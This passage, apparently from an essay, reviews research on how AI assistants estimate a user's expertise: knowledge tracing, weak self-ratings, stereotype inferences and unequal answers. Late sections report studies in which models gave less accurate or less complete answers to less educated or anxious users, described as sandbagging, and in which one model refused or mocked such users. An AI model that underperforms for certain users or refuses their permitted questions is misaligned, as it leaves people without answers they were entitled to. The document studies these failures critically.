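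Researchers can check estimates of knowledge directly only when they simulate the students. Cook and colleagues did this for UNVaMP and report that its estimates behaved well under controlled conditions. For the mathematics platform in the 2021 example, DKT's estimates for simulated students differed from the true values by about 0.03 on average. These checks can expose a faulty method, but simulated students learn and answer only in the ways their designers chose.

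An assistant often doesn't even have later answers to check its estimates against, because most users leave without showing whether they understood. It could ask questions to test their understanding, but if it asks them only when its estimate is uncertain, its developers won't learn how often its confident estimates are wrong. To measure that, they would need answers from a random sample of the users for whom it made confident estimates.

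## What a conversation reveals about expertise

An assistant rarely has graded answers, so most of its evidence about a user comes from what the user writes. Each sign of knowledge in a message still has a guess rate and a slip rate, just as an answer does in BKT.

For most signs nobody has measured these rates in ordinary conversation, but the likely causes of guesses and slips are clear enough:

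| Sign of knowledge | Why someone without the knowledge might show it | Why someone with it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to know the subject | Overrates themselves, or wants a less basic answer | Is modest, or never mentions it |
| Uses technical terms | Has copied them or just heard them | Writes plainly or briefly |
| Asks an advanced question | Took it from an assignment | Wants an overview, perhaps for someone else |
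| Gives correct reasoning | Is repeating someone else's argument | Sees no need to explain |
| Makes no errors | Has written too little to make one | Writes in a hurry |
| Accepts an explanation | Is being polite | Moves on without comment |

Technical terms and reasoning differ most in their guess rates. Suppose that 70% of users who understand p-values mention the "null hypothesis" when they ask about a drug trial's result, as do 50% of those who don't. Using the term then multiplies the odds that a user understands p-values by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Suppose also that 20% of those who understand p-values add that the conclusion depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial, and only 1% of the others do. That remark multiplies the odds by 20. Leaving it out multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or 0.81, so an assistant learns a lot from good reasoning but very little from its absence.

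An error can also be strong evidence, though only about one knowledge component. Suppose half of the people who misunderstand p-values would write that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true, and 5% of those who understand p-values would write it carelessly. An assistant that reads this claim should then divide its odds that the user understands p-values by ten.

A question that applies an explanation to a new case is better evidence of understanding than "Thanks, that makes sense," which is easy to write whether or not the user understood. For example, after an explanation of p-values, a user might ask whether the same p-value would mean less for a drug that nobody expected to work. That question is much harder to ask without understanding the explanation.

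### Whether people can rate themselves

The simplest way to learn what a user knows is to ask, but self-ratings are often weak evidence. According to *People have modest, not good, insight into their face recognition ability*, Zell and Krizan combined meta-analyses from many fields and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their ability and their actual performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, this means that of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating performs better about 59% of the time.

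Some self-ratings are much better than that. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), knowledge workers' self-ratings correlated with their test scores at 0.71 for machine learning and 0.60 for language models. With a correlation of 0.71, the person with the higher self-rating would be the better performer of two about 75% of the time. But *Exploring Higher Education Competencies through Spreadsheet Self-Assessment and Time* (2024) found only a weak connection between students' ratings of their spreadsheet knowledge and their test results.

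The mix of people in a study may explain part of this variation. *Investigating people’s metacognitive insight into their own face abilities* points out that including people with unusual abilities can inflate the correlation. People usually know whether they are beginners or professionals, but two students on the same course may have little idea which of them knows more.

People who know little about a subject sometimes claim to be experts in it. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), 175 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning on a five-point scale and took a test. The 92 low scorers were spread almost evenly over the five ratings, so about one in five of them claimed to be an expert, which in knowledge tracing would be a guess rate of 20%. Even if every high scorer claimed expertise, the claim would multiply the odds that someone is a high scorer rather than a low scorer by only about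 five. More low scorers than high scorers called themselves experts, partly because only 19 people scored high.

Self-ratings also depend on when and how someone asks for them. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) had developers rate their Java expertise twice in one survey. It found that neither self-ratings nor years of experience gave consistent results across the study's settings.

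Asking people how well they judge themselves is unlikely to help. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, compared people's reports of how well they monitor their own performance with their confidence ratings during tasks. People who reported better monitoring tended to be worse at it on many of the measures.

In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) tested self-ratings in conversation. They collected 515 dialogues between people and a chatbot that recommended bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes or smartwatches. Participants first rated themselves as novice, intermediate or expert, then judged whether 30 factual statements about the product were true. Next, they read a story about someone's needs and had up to 15 minutes to find the product that met them by talking to the chatbot. Participants earned a £1 bonus if they chose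 correctly, and 39.3% did.

Self-ratings were only weakly related to test scores, and many people who called themselves intermediate or expert did badly on the test. Kostric and colleagues then compared how often each group found the right product:

| How they classified participants | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| Test score (bottom and top fifths) | 35.9% | 40.4% |

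They concluded that the test was the better measure. They called the reversal under self-rating compelling evidence of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves.

These gaps are too small to support that conclusion. Each group in the second row has about 103 people, so a gap of 4.5 points is a difference of about five people, and the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 13 points. The gap in the first row is larger, at 8 points, but it could also easily be luck. Even if all 515 participants had called themselves novices or experts, in equal numbers, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in sixteen. Some called themselves intermediate, so the comparison includes fewer people and chance would produce such a gap more often.

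The type of product affected participants' success far more than either classification did. They found the right bicycle 67.9% of the time and the right camera 29.1% of the time. Finding the right product was an imperfect test of knowledge, because the chatbot had the answer and shaped its explanations to guide people towards it.

The weak link between self-ratings and test scores is better evidence that self-ratings are unreliable than that people are overconfident. On a three-level scale, people at either end can only err towards the middle, so random errors would make low scorers look overconfident and high scorers look modest.

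### Borrowed words and unnecessary questions

The assistant's own messages can raise the guess rate of a sign during a conversation, because they give the user new words and ideas. Suppose that, if asked, 90% of people who understand p-values and 5% of those who don't would say that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true. The remark then multiplies the odds that a user understands p-values by 18. If the assistant has just explained the point, perhaps 60% of those who don't understand p-values could repeat it, and the same remark multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

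This kind of contamination may have affected the dialogues that Kostric and colleagues collected. They compared the words that high and low scorers used, and "range" was typical of bicycle experts. One of the chatbot's questions was whether weight or range mattered more, so a participant could have picked up the word by answering it. The word "bird" was typical of camera novices and probably came from a story about photographing birds on a nature reserve.

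People can also copy technical terms from outside the conversation. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) studied 40 students who used a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business. The software blocked pasting, but the students had printed instructions and could type the terms from them. One chemistry instruction was to discuss how molecular symmetry relates to "spectroscopic properties", including infrared and Raman activity. A student who had chosen the second-lowest of five expertise levels asked the chatbot to explain "correlation with spectroscopic properties(e.g. IR and Raman activity)". The question sounds advanced, but nearly all its technical language is in the instructions.

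Users also ask about things they already know. In the same study, a student who rated themselves an expert asked the chatbot for all the information it had on two methods of scheduling computer processes. A language model estimating expertise from the text alone classified this student as a novice because the request was so broad. An expert might ask such a question to test the assistant, to save time writing something they could write themselves, or to get an explanation to send to a colleague.

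An assistant can reduce the first kind of contamination by checking whether a phrase appeared in its own earlier messages. Kostric and colleagues told language models to list the technical phrases the user had introduced and base their estimates on those. This instruction raised accuracy in three of four tests, by 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with a prompt that asked for a judgement of the whole conversation. In the fourth test, which gave Llama 3.3 worked examples, accuracy fell from 49% to 21%, so the instruction isn't reliable.

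Pasted text is harder to interpret because the assistant can't see where it came from. A polished methods section may be the user's own work, a colleague's, or another chatbot's. Asking who wrote it is more useful than inferring the user's expertise from its style.

### Tracing knowledge through a tutoring dialogue

Expertise is easier to estimate from tutoring dialogues than from ordinary conversation, because the tutor asks questions that have right answers. Even so, software must first determine which replies are answers, whether they are right, and which knowledge components they involve.

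Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, applied knowledge tracing to tutoring dialogues in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o read each complete dialogue and labelled the student's replies as right, wrong or not applicable. It also matched each of the tutor's questions to Common Core standards for school mathematics in the United States, which served as the knowledge components.

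In the second stage, Scarlatos and colleagues trained LLMKT, a version of the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether the student's next reply would be right. Given the dialogue up to the tutor's latest question, the model scores "True" and "False" as answers to whether the student has mastered each component. Comparing the two scores gives a number between 0 and 1 for each component, and the average across components is the predicted probability that the reply will be right.

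In one dialogue, the tutor gave two points, X and Z, and asked how to find a point Y between them such that XY is three times as long as YZ. LLMKT's response probability was 0.53, and the student correctly began by calculating the distance from X to Z. The tutor then asked how to use this distance. LLMKT assigned 0.32 and 0.35 to the two relevant components, and its response probability was 0.33. The student wrongly divided the distance by three instead of four.

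Scarlatos and colleagues call the numbers for individual components mastery levels, but these numbers, like DKT's predictions, aren't mastery probabilities. In this dialogue, LLMKT's figure for dividing a line in a given ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.35 after a correct answer, even though the student hadn't become less knowledgeable. The figure apparently fell because the second question was harder.

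Scarlatos and colleagues tested LLMKT on two sets of dialogues. CoMTA contains 153 conversations between real students and Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo. MathDial contains 2,823 conversations in which people tutored students simulated by GPT-3.5.

| | CoMTA (real students) | MathDial (simulated students) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of BKT | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| AUC of DKT | 0.532 | 0.632 |
| AUC of LLMKT | 0.658 | 0.767 |
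| Accuracy of LLMKT | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome | 57.8% | 52.6% |

With real students, LLMKT ranked replies better than chance but was hardly more accurate than assuming that every reply would be right. The older methods had little data to learn from, since CoMTA has only 623 labelled replies covering 164 components, whereas the specialised models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested had half a million answers. When data are scarce, a language model has an advantage because it can use the text of the question.

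Real students were also hard to predict because they often didn't answer the question. Some asked for clarification, skipped to the final solution, or requested a different problem. The conversations were also short, with four or five labelled replies on average, which meant many components came up with no earlier evidence about them.

The labels are another source of error. Three former mathematics teachers reviewed a sample and accepted 93% of GPT-4o's judgements about whether replies were right. But GPT-4o had read the whole dialogue, including how the tutor reacted to each reply. For the last reply in a dialogue, which has no reaction after it, GPT-4o agreed with the dataset's own labels only 76% of the time. An assistant in a live conversation always lacks that reaction, because it has to judge the latest reply.

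GPT-4o also sometimes labelled a reply as correct when a tutor asked whether a student knew a concept and the student said no.

### Separating ability from difficulty

LLMKT's falling estimate after a right answer suggests measuring the difficulty of each question separately. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, do this by giving a language model two prompts. One asks for a one-word judgement of the student's ability, and the other asks for a one-word judgement of how hard the tutor's next question is. The software then makes three calculations:

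1. Ability, θ, is the model's score for the word "GOOD" minus its score for "BAD".
2. Difficulty, d, is its score for "HARD" minus its score for "EASY".
3. The response probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d))), where training sets α, which controls how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction.

This is the simple formula from item response theory with one extra parameter. The extra parameter accounts for hints, which can make a question easier without changing what the student knows.

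Huang and colleagues tested the method on MathDial and on 1,966 conversations between human tutors and real students at Eedi. It had an AUC of 0.653 on the Eedi data, compared with 0.649 for LLMKT, and 0.766 on MathDial, compared with 0.760. Its accuracy on the Eedi data was 64.3%, compared with 64.2% for LLMKT. These gains are tiny, and a stronger reason to use the method is that a tutor could see why it predicts a wrong answer.

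That depends on whether the two estimates measure what their names suggest. The difficulty estimates have some support, since their averages for each knowledge component correlated at 0.37 with the share of replies that students got wrong.

The ability estimates are more doubtful. In one Eedi dialogue, a student worked with a diagram of a bar split into four boxes, three of which represented 15. The student got four of five labelled replies wrong, yet the ability estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.63. Near the end, the tutor asked how many boxes the 15 covered, and the student answered "All of the bar" and then "1".

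Huang and colleagues interpret the rise as gradual learning with the tutor's help, which is possible. But, as with UNVaMP's proficiency scale, the predictions don't determine where zero is. If the model's scores for both ability and difficulty tend to rise as a dialogue gets longer, ability will seem to grow even if the student learns nothing.

### Estimating general expertise from a transcript

A general-purpose assistant usually needs to estimate a user's expertise more broadly than by predicting whether their next reply will be right. Kostric and colleagues asked language models to read their product conversations and classify each person as a novice, intermediate or expert, then checked the classifications against the test scores.

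There were some differences for the models to find. Participants in the top fifth on the test wrote more than those in the bottom fifth, and mentioned more specific features, such as disc brakes:

| Average for each participant | Bottom fifth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 9.87 | 10.68 |
| Words per message | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Specific features mentioned | 6.80 | 9.01 |
| Intended uses mentioned | 4.59 | 5.38 |

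However, the high scorers mentioned more specific features almost entirely because they wrote more. Multiplying messages by words per message gives about 138 words for the low scorers and 185 for the high scorers, so both groups mentioned about 4.9 specific features per 100 words. An assistant that counted technical details would mostly be measuring how much people wrote. Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that talkativeness, style, personality and command of the language may affect such signals.

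The researchers tried GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 with several prompts, and also trained two smaller models on 310 of the conversations. Accuracy ranged from 21.3% to 52.4%. Novices were the bottom fifth on the test and experts the top fifth, so always answering "intermediate" would be right about 60% of the time, more often than any of the models. The most accurate model, ModernBERT, came closest to this by choosing "intermediate" for most people.

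A system with high accuracy is still useless if it never identifies a novice or an expert. Kostric and colleagues also report macro-F1. For each level, this measure combines the share of people at that level whom the model identified with the share of people it assigned to that level who belonged there. It then averages the results across levels. Llama 3.3 had the best score, 0.382. Random guesses in the correct proportions would score about 0.33, so the models extracted very little from these conversations. The strongest current models might extract more, but only if people's messages contain the evidence.

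### Predicting what people say about themselves

Longer records don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) used more than seven years of an organisation's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Seven language models picked out skills and technical terms from each person's messages and judged whether the person knew them. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge of these terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

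The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from the self-ratings by 21.13 points on average, and the worst, GPT-4o, by 33.38. If the self-ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25, and only the two Gemini models did better than that. The real ratings may have been spread differently, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that an error of 21 points isn't obviously good. The test also left out any knowledge that people had never revealed at work, because the models chose the terms from the messages.

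The number of messages per person ranged from 3 to 10,819. Errors tended to be large for people with very few messages, but beyond that point more messages did not steadily reduce them. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many messages were greetings, acknowledgements or arrangements, and that people's self-ratings included knowledge they seldom discussed in chat.

In *ExPerT*, Park and colleagues report much smaller errors. Before sending each question to the chatbot, their 40 students rated their own expertise on it from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). This produced 1,270 rated questions. GPT-4.1 then predicted each rating from the wording of the question and from how the student had typed it, including the time between keystrokes and the use of backspace. For each prediction, it also received ten other questions from the same student, with the student's ratings.

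The students chose novice for 651 questions, beginner for 245, intermediate for 209, proficient for 120 and expert for 45. Always predicting "novice" would therefore give an average error of (245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) / 1,270, or 0.95 levels. The table puts this beside the results that Park and colleagues report:

| Method | Average error (levels) |
|---|---|
| Best of the earlier methods they tested | 1.162 |
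| Always predicting "novice" | 0.95 |
| Typing only | 0.790 |
| Wording only | 0.488 |
| Wording and typing | 0.398 |

Park and colleagues' method cut the error by 58% compared with always predicting "novice", which is a substantial reduction. They emphasise the 65.7% reduction compared with the best earlier method, but that earlier method did worse than always predicting "novice".

Much of GPT-4.1's accuracy probably came from the student's earlier ratings. The prompt instructed it to start from the level that best matched the student's examples and normally to move no more than one level from it. Errors were larger when the examples came from other students. A more demanding test would compare GPT-4.1 with a method that repeats the student's most common rating among the ten examples without reading the new question. An assistant has no such ratings for a new user.

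The predictions are also of self-ratings, so perfect predictions would reproduce any mistakes students made in rating themselves. Park and colleagues give some evidence that the ratings reflected knowledge. On a nine-question quiz after the tasks, students who had called themselves novices in a subject averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, and those who had called themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7. But the quiz came after 25 minutes of research on each topic, and few students were in the top group. Some students also changed their ratings during a session, raising them as a topic became familiar or lowering them when they met an unexpected concept.

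Typing added less information, reducing the error from 0.488 to 0.398. Students who rated themselves higher typed technical terms faster and more evenly, which could help distinguish a familiar term from one copied from an instruction sheet. However, Park and colleagues warn that fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can also change how someone types, and that recording keystrokes raises privacy concerns. Pasted text has no typing rhythm to analyse, so the method would lose this signal in many ordinary conversations where contamination is most likely.

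## Group averages, stereotypes and unequal answers

When an assistant knows almost nothing about a user, its best forecast is an average over other people. BKT also starts from an average, since its initial knowledge parameter is the estimated share of students who know the component before the first exercise. Someone still has to choose the group to average over, which could be everybody or only people who share the user's job, age or nationality.

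Suppose 200 people ask an assistant about p-values, 100 from each of two professions. In the first profession 70 people understand p-values, and in the second 40 do. An assistant that ignores profession gives everyone a 55% chance of understanding them. One that uses profession estimates 70% for the first group and 40% for the second, which lowers the average Brier score from 0.248 to 0.225. The statistical case for using group information is therefore sound if the percentages are right.

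The improvement is unevenly spread, however:

| | People | Squared error, ignoring profession | Squared error, using profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profession, understand p-values | 70 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| First profession, don't understand | 30 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Second profession, understand p-values | 40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Second profession, don't understand | 60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The forecast improves for 130 people who are typical of their profession and gets worse for 70 who aren't. The errors keep falling on the same people, even if they are smaller overall. A knowledgeable member of the second profession will be underestimated again in the next conversation, and by every other assistant that uses the same average.

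The percentages may also be wrong. If 55% of both professions understand p-values, forecasting 70% and 40% raises the average score to 0.270, which is worse than ignoring profession. If the real gap is 15 points and the assistant believes it is 30, the score is 0.248, the same as if it had ignored profession, so doubling a real difference cancels the whole benefit. The difference can also run in an unexpected direction, as in the survey by Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel, where specialists misread a p-value more often than doctoral students did.

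Another objection is that relying on group averages is unfair even if they are accurate. People can't change what others in their group know, and users can't correct an assumption they don't realise the assistant has made.

Ignoring who the user is can also do harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scored the safety of three models' answers to health and finance questions on a seven-point scale. The answers scored 5 when rated without information about the user, but 3 when the scoring took into account the circumstances of highly vulnerable users. This supports using facts that change the right answer, such as a user's debts or illnesses, much more strongly than it supports guessing what people know from their group.

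### When a first guess persists

A group average does little harm if good evidence soon overrides it. In the example, the odds of understanding p-values are 3.5 times as high for the first profession as for the second. New evidence multiplies both odds by the same number, so that ratio never changes, but the gap between the probabilities can shrink quickly. The multipliers here come from the earlier examples of a user who mentions the "null hypothesis" and one who explains that the conclusion depends on how likely the drug was to work:

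| Evidence | First profession | Second profession | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Uses the technical term (odds × 1.4) | 77% | 48% | 28 points |
| Gives the correct reasoning (odds × 20) | 98% | 93% | 5 points |

One piece of good reasoning from a user nearly removes the effect of their profession on the assistant's estimate of their expertise, while a technical term barely reduces that effect. Since most messages contain only weak evidence, a group average can influence an assistant's answers for a long time.

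It lasts even longer if it changes how the assistant interprets the evidence. Suppose the assistant suspects that people in the second profession have copied their good reasoning, and raises its guess rate for them from 1% to 10%. The same remark then multiplies their odds by 2 instead of 20, and the estimate rises only from 40% to 57%. The assistant may also prevent evidence from appearing, because someone who gets a very basic explanation will probably just reply "thanks", which doesn't show how much they know.

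Memory features can make a guess permanent. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) simulated users who, while chatting about something unrelated such as organising a garage, mentioned that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models then wrote notes for later conversations. Four recorded the remark in at least 99% of cases and the fifth in 78%. One model wrote that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", which turned a passing remark into a general trait without recording where it came from or how uncertain it was.

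### One model for slow and fast learners

Using a single average for everybody isn't neutral either. Doroudi and Brunskill showed this in 2019 by simulating students who differed only in how fast they learned. No student had the skill at the start, and the guess and slip rates were both 0.2. Slow learners had a 5% chance of acquiring the skill at each exercise, and fast learners had a 30% chance.

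They fitted one BKT model to an equal mix of the two and got a learning rate of about 10%, which is too high for a slow learner. If the estimate after an answer is 0.80, the shared model adds 0.019 for learning instead of the correct 0.010. These excesses add up, so the tutor stops too early.

Doroudi and Brunskill then let several methods decide when 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners could stop practising. Extra exercises are those that students did after they had already learned the skill:

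| Method | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BKT model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The correct BKT model for each type | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Stop after three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Stop after five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

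With the shared model, 2.9% of all students finished without the skill, compared with 2.5% with the correct models, but nearly all the students who failed under the shared model were slow learners. Fast learners did slightly worse with their own model because it let them stop sooner. The remaining one-point gap was not systematic and sometimes reversed at other learning rates.

The shared model was still far better than giving every student the same number of exercises, which would have taken about 46 extra exercises per student to make the gap as small.

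These results don't support a separate model for each demographic group. The correct models worked because Doroudi and Brunskill knew which students were slow, and a real tutor doesn't. Any demographic group contains both slow and fast learners, so a model fitted to the group would average over them again.

Their second case shows that separate models can fail even when each student's type is known. The students improved gradually, as in the simulation that produced slip rates above 40%, but BKT still modeled learning as a single step. When the shared model classified students as having mastered the skill, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next exercise correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate BKT model to each type lowered these chances to 45% and 56%, leaving the gap at 11 points.

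A model that assumed gradual learning, and estimated each student's ability and speed from that student's own answers, stopped at 95.5% for slow learners and 96.2% for fast ones. Its assumption about learning was correct, which gave it an advantage. When Doroudi and Brunskill used it on the students who learned in one step, almost all of them acquired the skill, but slow learners did 19 extra exercises on average. In both cases, using each student's own answers closed the gap between slow and fast learners but took more time.

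### What language models infer from stereotypes

A language model can learn associations between groups and interests from its training text, without being given a table of group averages. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this in *Reading Between the Prompts* with 14,000 artificial conversations. In each one, a simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then asked for advice in six more messages. Some users asked about neutral things such as bread, and others about things that people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup or beer.

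The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, to find out what three small open models had inferred about users. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified users as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers when users directly asked which group they belonged to. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to learn what it has assumed about a user.

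Users who stated their identity were stereotyped less often, but it still happened. When white users of Gemma talked about things stereotypically associated with another race, the probe predicted that race more often than the one they had stated. In Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender for as many as 38.6% of users who had stated theirs.

A probe may partly be detecting the topic rather than a belief about the user, since six messages about Asian food would leave traces in the activations anyway. But after users discussed things associated with a different gender from their own, Gemma's answers also changed. It mentioned that other gender in an additional 8% to 26% of its answers to requests such as writing a story about the user.

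Real conversations contain fewer stereotypes than these. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) introduced a test that asks a model the same question after different people's conversations and compares the answers. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to more than 34,000 conversations from people who had reported their demographics. Many differences between groups were statistically significant, but they were small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Individual conversations could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000.

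The topic of the conversation mattered more than the user's group. These are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended after two users' conversations:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

The models also seemed to have little information about their users. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, predicted seven user characteristics from the conversations. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

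Topics can still produce unequal treatment, because different groups talk about different things. Younger people discussed job searches more often, and conversations about job searches led the models to recommend lower salaries. Younger users could thus receive slightly lower figures without the model inferring their age. Telling the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics helped only with political questions. This may be because an instruction to ignore age doesn't remove a difference that comes from the topic.

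### Whether less educated users get worse answers

In 2022 Perez and colleagues reported that language models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed uneducated, and called this sandbagging. Their test put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that the test used models that were not publicly available and that no results were reported for questions without a biography.

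Two later tests of the claim gave different results. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested six models on 750 hand-checked reasoning problems. Adding a biography of either an educated or an uneducated user lowered accuracy by about 1%, and accuracy was 0.1% higher for the uneducated user than for the educated one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

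Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. All three did significantly worse on TruthfulQA when given a less educated user's biography than when given none. On school science questions, only Claude showed a clear drop for these users. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% with no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking.

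The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. A model can match a user's presumed beliefs more easily on a question about a popular myth than on an arithmetic problem. The biographies may also have exaggerated the effect, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. Some of Claude's replies imitated the user's supposed speech, which suggests that it treated the biography partly as a character to play.

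All these models are now out of date. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, although MIT News reported the findings in February 2026, after a conference presentation.

In November 2026, Cahyono ran a test with 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator during a power cut, and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user. Two other models judged whether each answer contained the information the user needed to decide safely. An answer counted as incomplete only if both found a critical point missing.

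Adding a note that the user had left school at 15 had no clear effect on any of the five models. The largest effect of any identity was for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose share of incomplete answers rose by 8 points when the note said that English was the user's second language. Even that may not be a response to the user's identity. Other kinds of note had these effects on the share of incomplete answers:

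| What the assistant remembers | Gemini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the facts of the situation | 16% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Also three irrelevant facts | 28% | 6% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Also that the user works in the relevant profession | 20% | 9% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Also that the user is anxious and bad with numbers | 38% | 18% | 19% | 10% | 12% |
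| Also that the user prefers short, simple answers | 64% | 23% | 27% | 12% | 14% |

Three irrelevant facts raised Gemini's figure by 12 points, more than the note about language did. Preferences and supposed weaknesses mattered far more than education. In one case, an anxious user was buying a house near a river. DeepSeek's reasoning included a decision to avoid numbers, and its answer left out the usual 30-day wait before flood insurance starts.

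The identity tests used one answer per question, so they could have missed an effect of a few points. Cahyono also tested inexpensive models, and the questions were written and checked by models, without review by experts in each field. Still, the tests would probably have detected a large, general penalty for low education.

How people write has a clearer effect on the answers they get. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same 60 medical questions in different words. When the wording was less technical and less structured, the answers left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Medically trained reviewers checked 230 of the answers and found no factual errors, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

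In *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), 34 open models answered writing requests that another model had translated from Chinese into English of varying fluency. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of 5 for each step up on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency, such as spelling or vocabulary. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Some of the fluency gap is hard to avoid, because a request with vague or missing content gives the model less information. But spelling and punctuation also mattered, even though they rarely change what a person is asking for.

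Claiming a profession can get a user better or worse answers. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented matched clinical cases as questions from patients or from doctors, and five models gave the doctors fuller answers. The main judge scored omissions from 0 to 4, and the average gap was 0.22. The two versions also differed in wording and in some clinical details, so the profession may account for only part of the gap.

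Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the reverse when they asked six models how to quit smoking. Five of the models gave fewer basic facts to users who described themselves as experts than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, giving novices an average of 4.17 out of seven kinds of fact and experts 2.74. These users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of expertise either.

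The two results are compatible. The patients in *IatroBench* mainly missed information that safety training makes models less likely to give, and a doctor's request seems to weaken that effect. The smoking questions were about ordinary facts, which a model may leave out if it assumes that an expert already knows them. A pharmacist who has forgotten one of those facts could therefore get a less useful answer by mentioning their job.

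### Safeguards

Estimating expertise separately for each subject limits the damage a wrong assumption can do. Students in a study by Park and colleagues rated their own expertise differently across subtopics of the same subject. A nurse may know a great deal about drug doses and little about p-values. If an assistant stores one general level for each user, it will apply its judgement about one subject to others where it has no evidence.

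The task usually gives better evidence of a user's expertise than the user's group does. A user who misreads a p-value of 0.03 needs the same correction whatever their job or education. A follow-up question about the correction would be a better guide to how much to explain than a job title.

An assistant can also decide what an answer must contain before it considers who is asking. Cahyono tested this with notes that described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. The model first listed the one to three points the user had to know, without seeing the notes, and then wrote a simple answer that included those points. This method reduced the share of incomplete answers from 68% to 44% for Gemini, from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek and from 23% to 10% for Claude Haiku. All three models still gave incomplete answers more often than they did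 without the notes.

Yousefi and colleagues tried a similar idea, which they call a factual floor. Their prompt listed the core facts that every user should receive when relevant, and left the model free to adapt its tone and vocabulary. Without the prompt, all six models mentioned prescription medicines for quitting smoking 32 to 67 points less often to teenagers than to adults. The prompt narrowed this gap by 25 to 62 points. However, it increased the total number of facts that some models gave and reduced it for others, so developers would have to test it on each model.

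US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents, so equal answers were not the right goal. Age changes what a good answer contains in this case, and the floor has to allow for that. But this doesn't mean an assistant should use age to guess how much someone understands.

Developers can check for unequal treatment by changing only what a message says about the user's group. They could send the message about the p-value several times, once with no personal details and then with a sentence saying the user is a nurse, a statistician or someone who left school at 15. Every version should get the same correction. They also need a version with an irrelevant sentence, such as the user's favourite colour, because Gemini's answers in Cahyono's test got worse when the notes contained any extra text.

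Small tests can miss real differences. If about 10% of answers are incomplete and each of two versions gets 100 independent answers, chance alone can produce a gap of 8 points. With 1,000 answers each, the gap from chance falls to less than 3 points. Large tests can make a trivial gap statistically significant, so developers should report the size of the gap as well as its significance.

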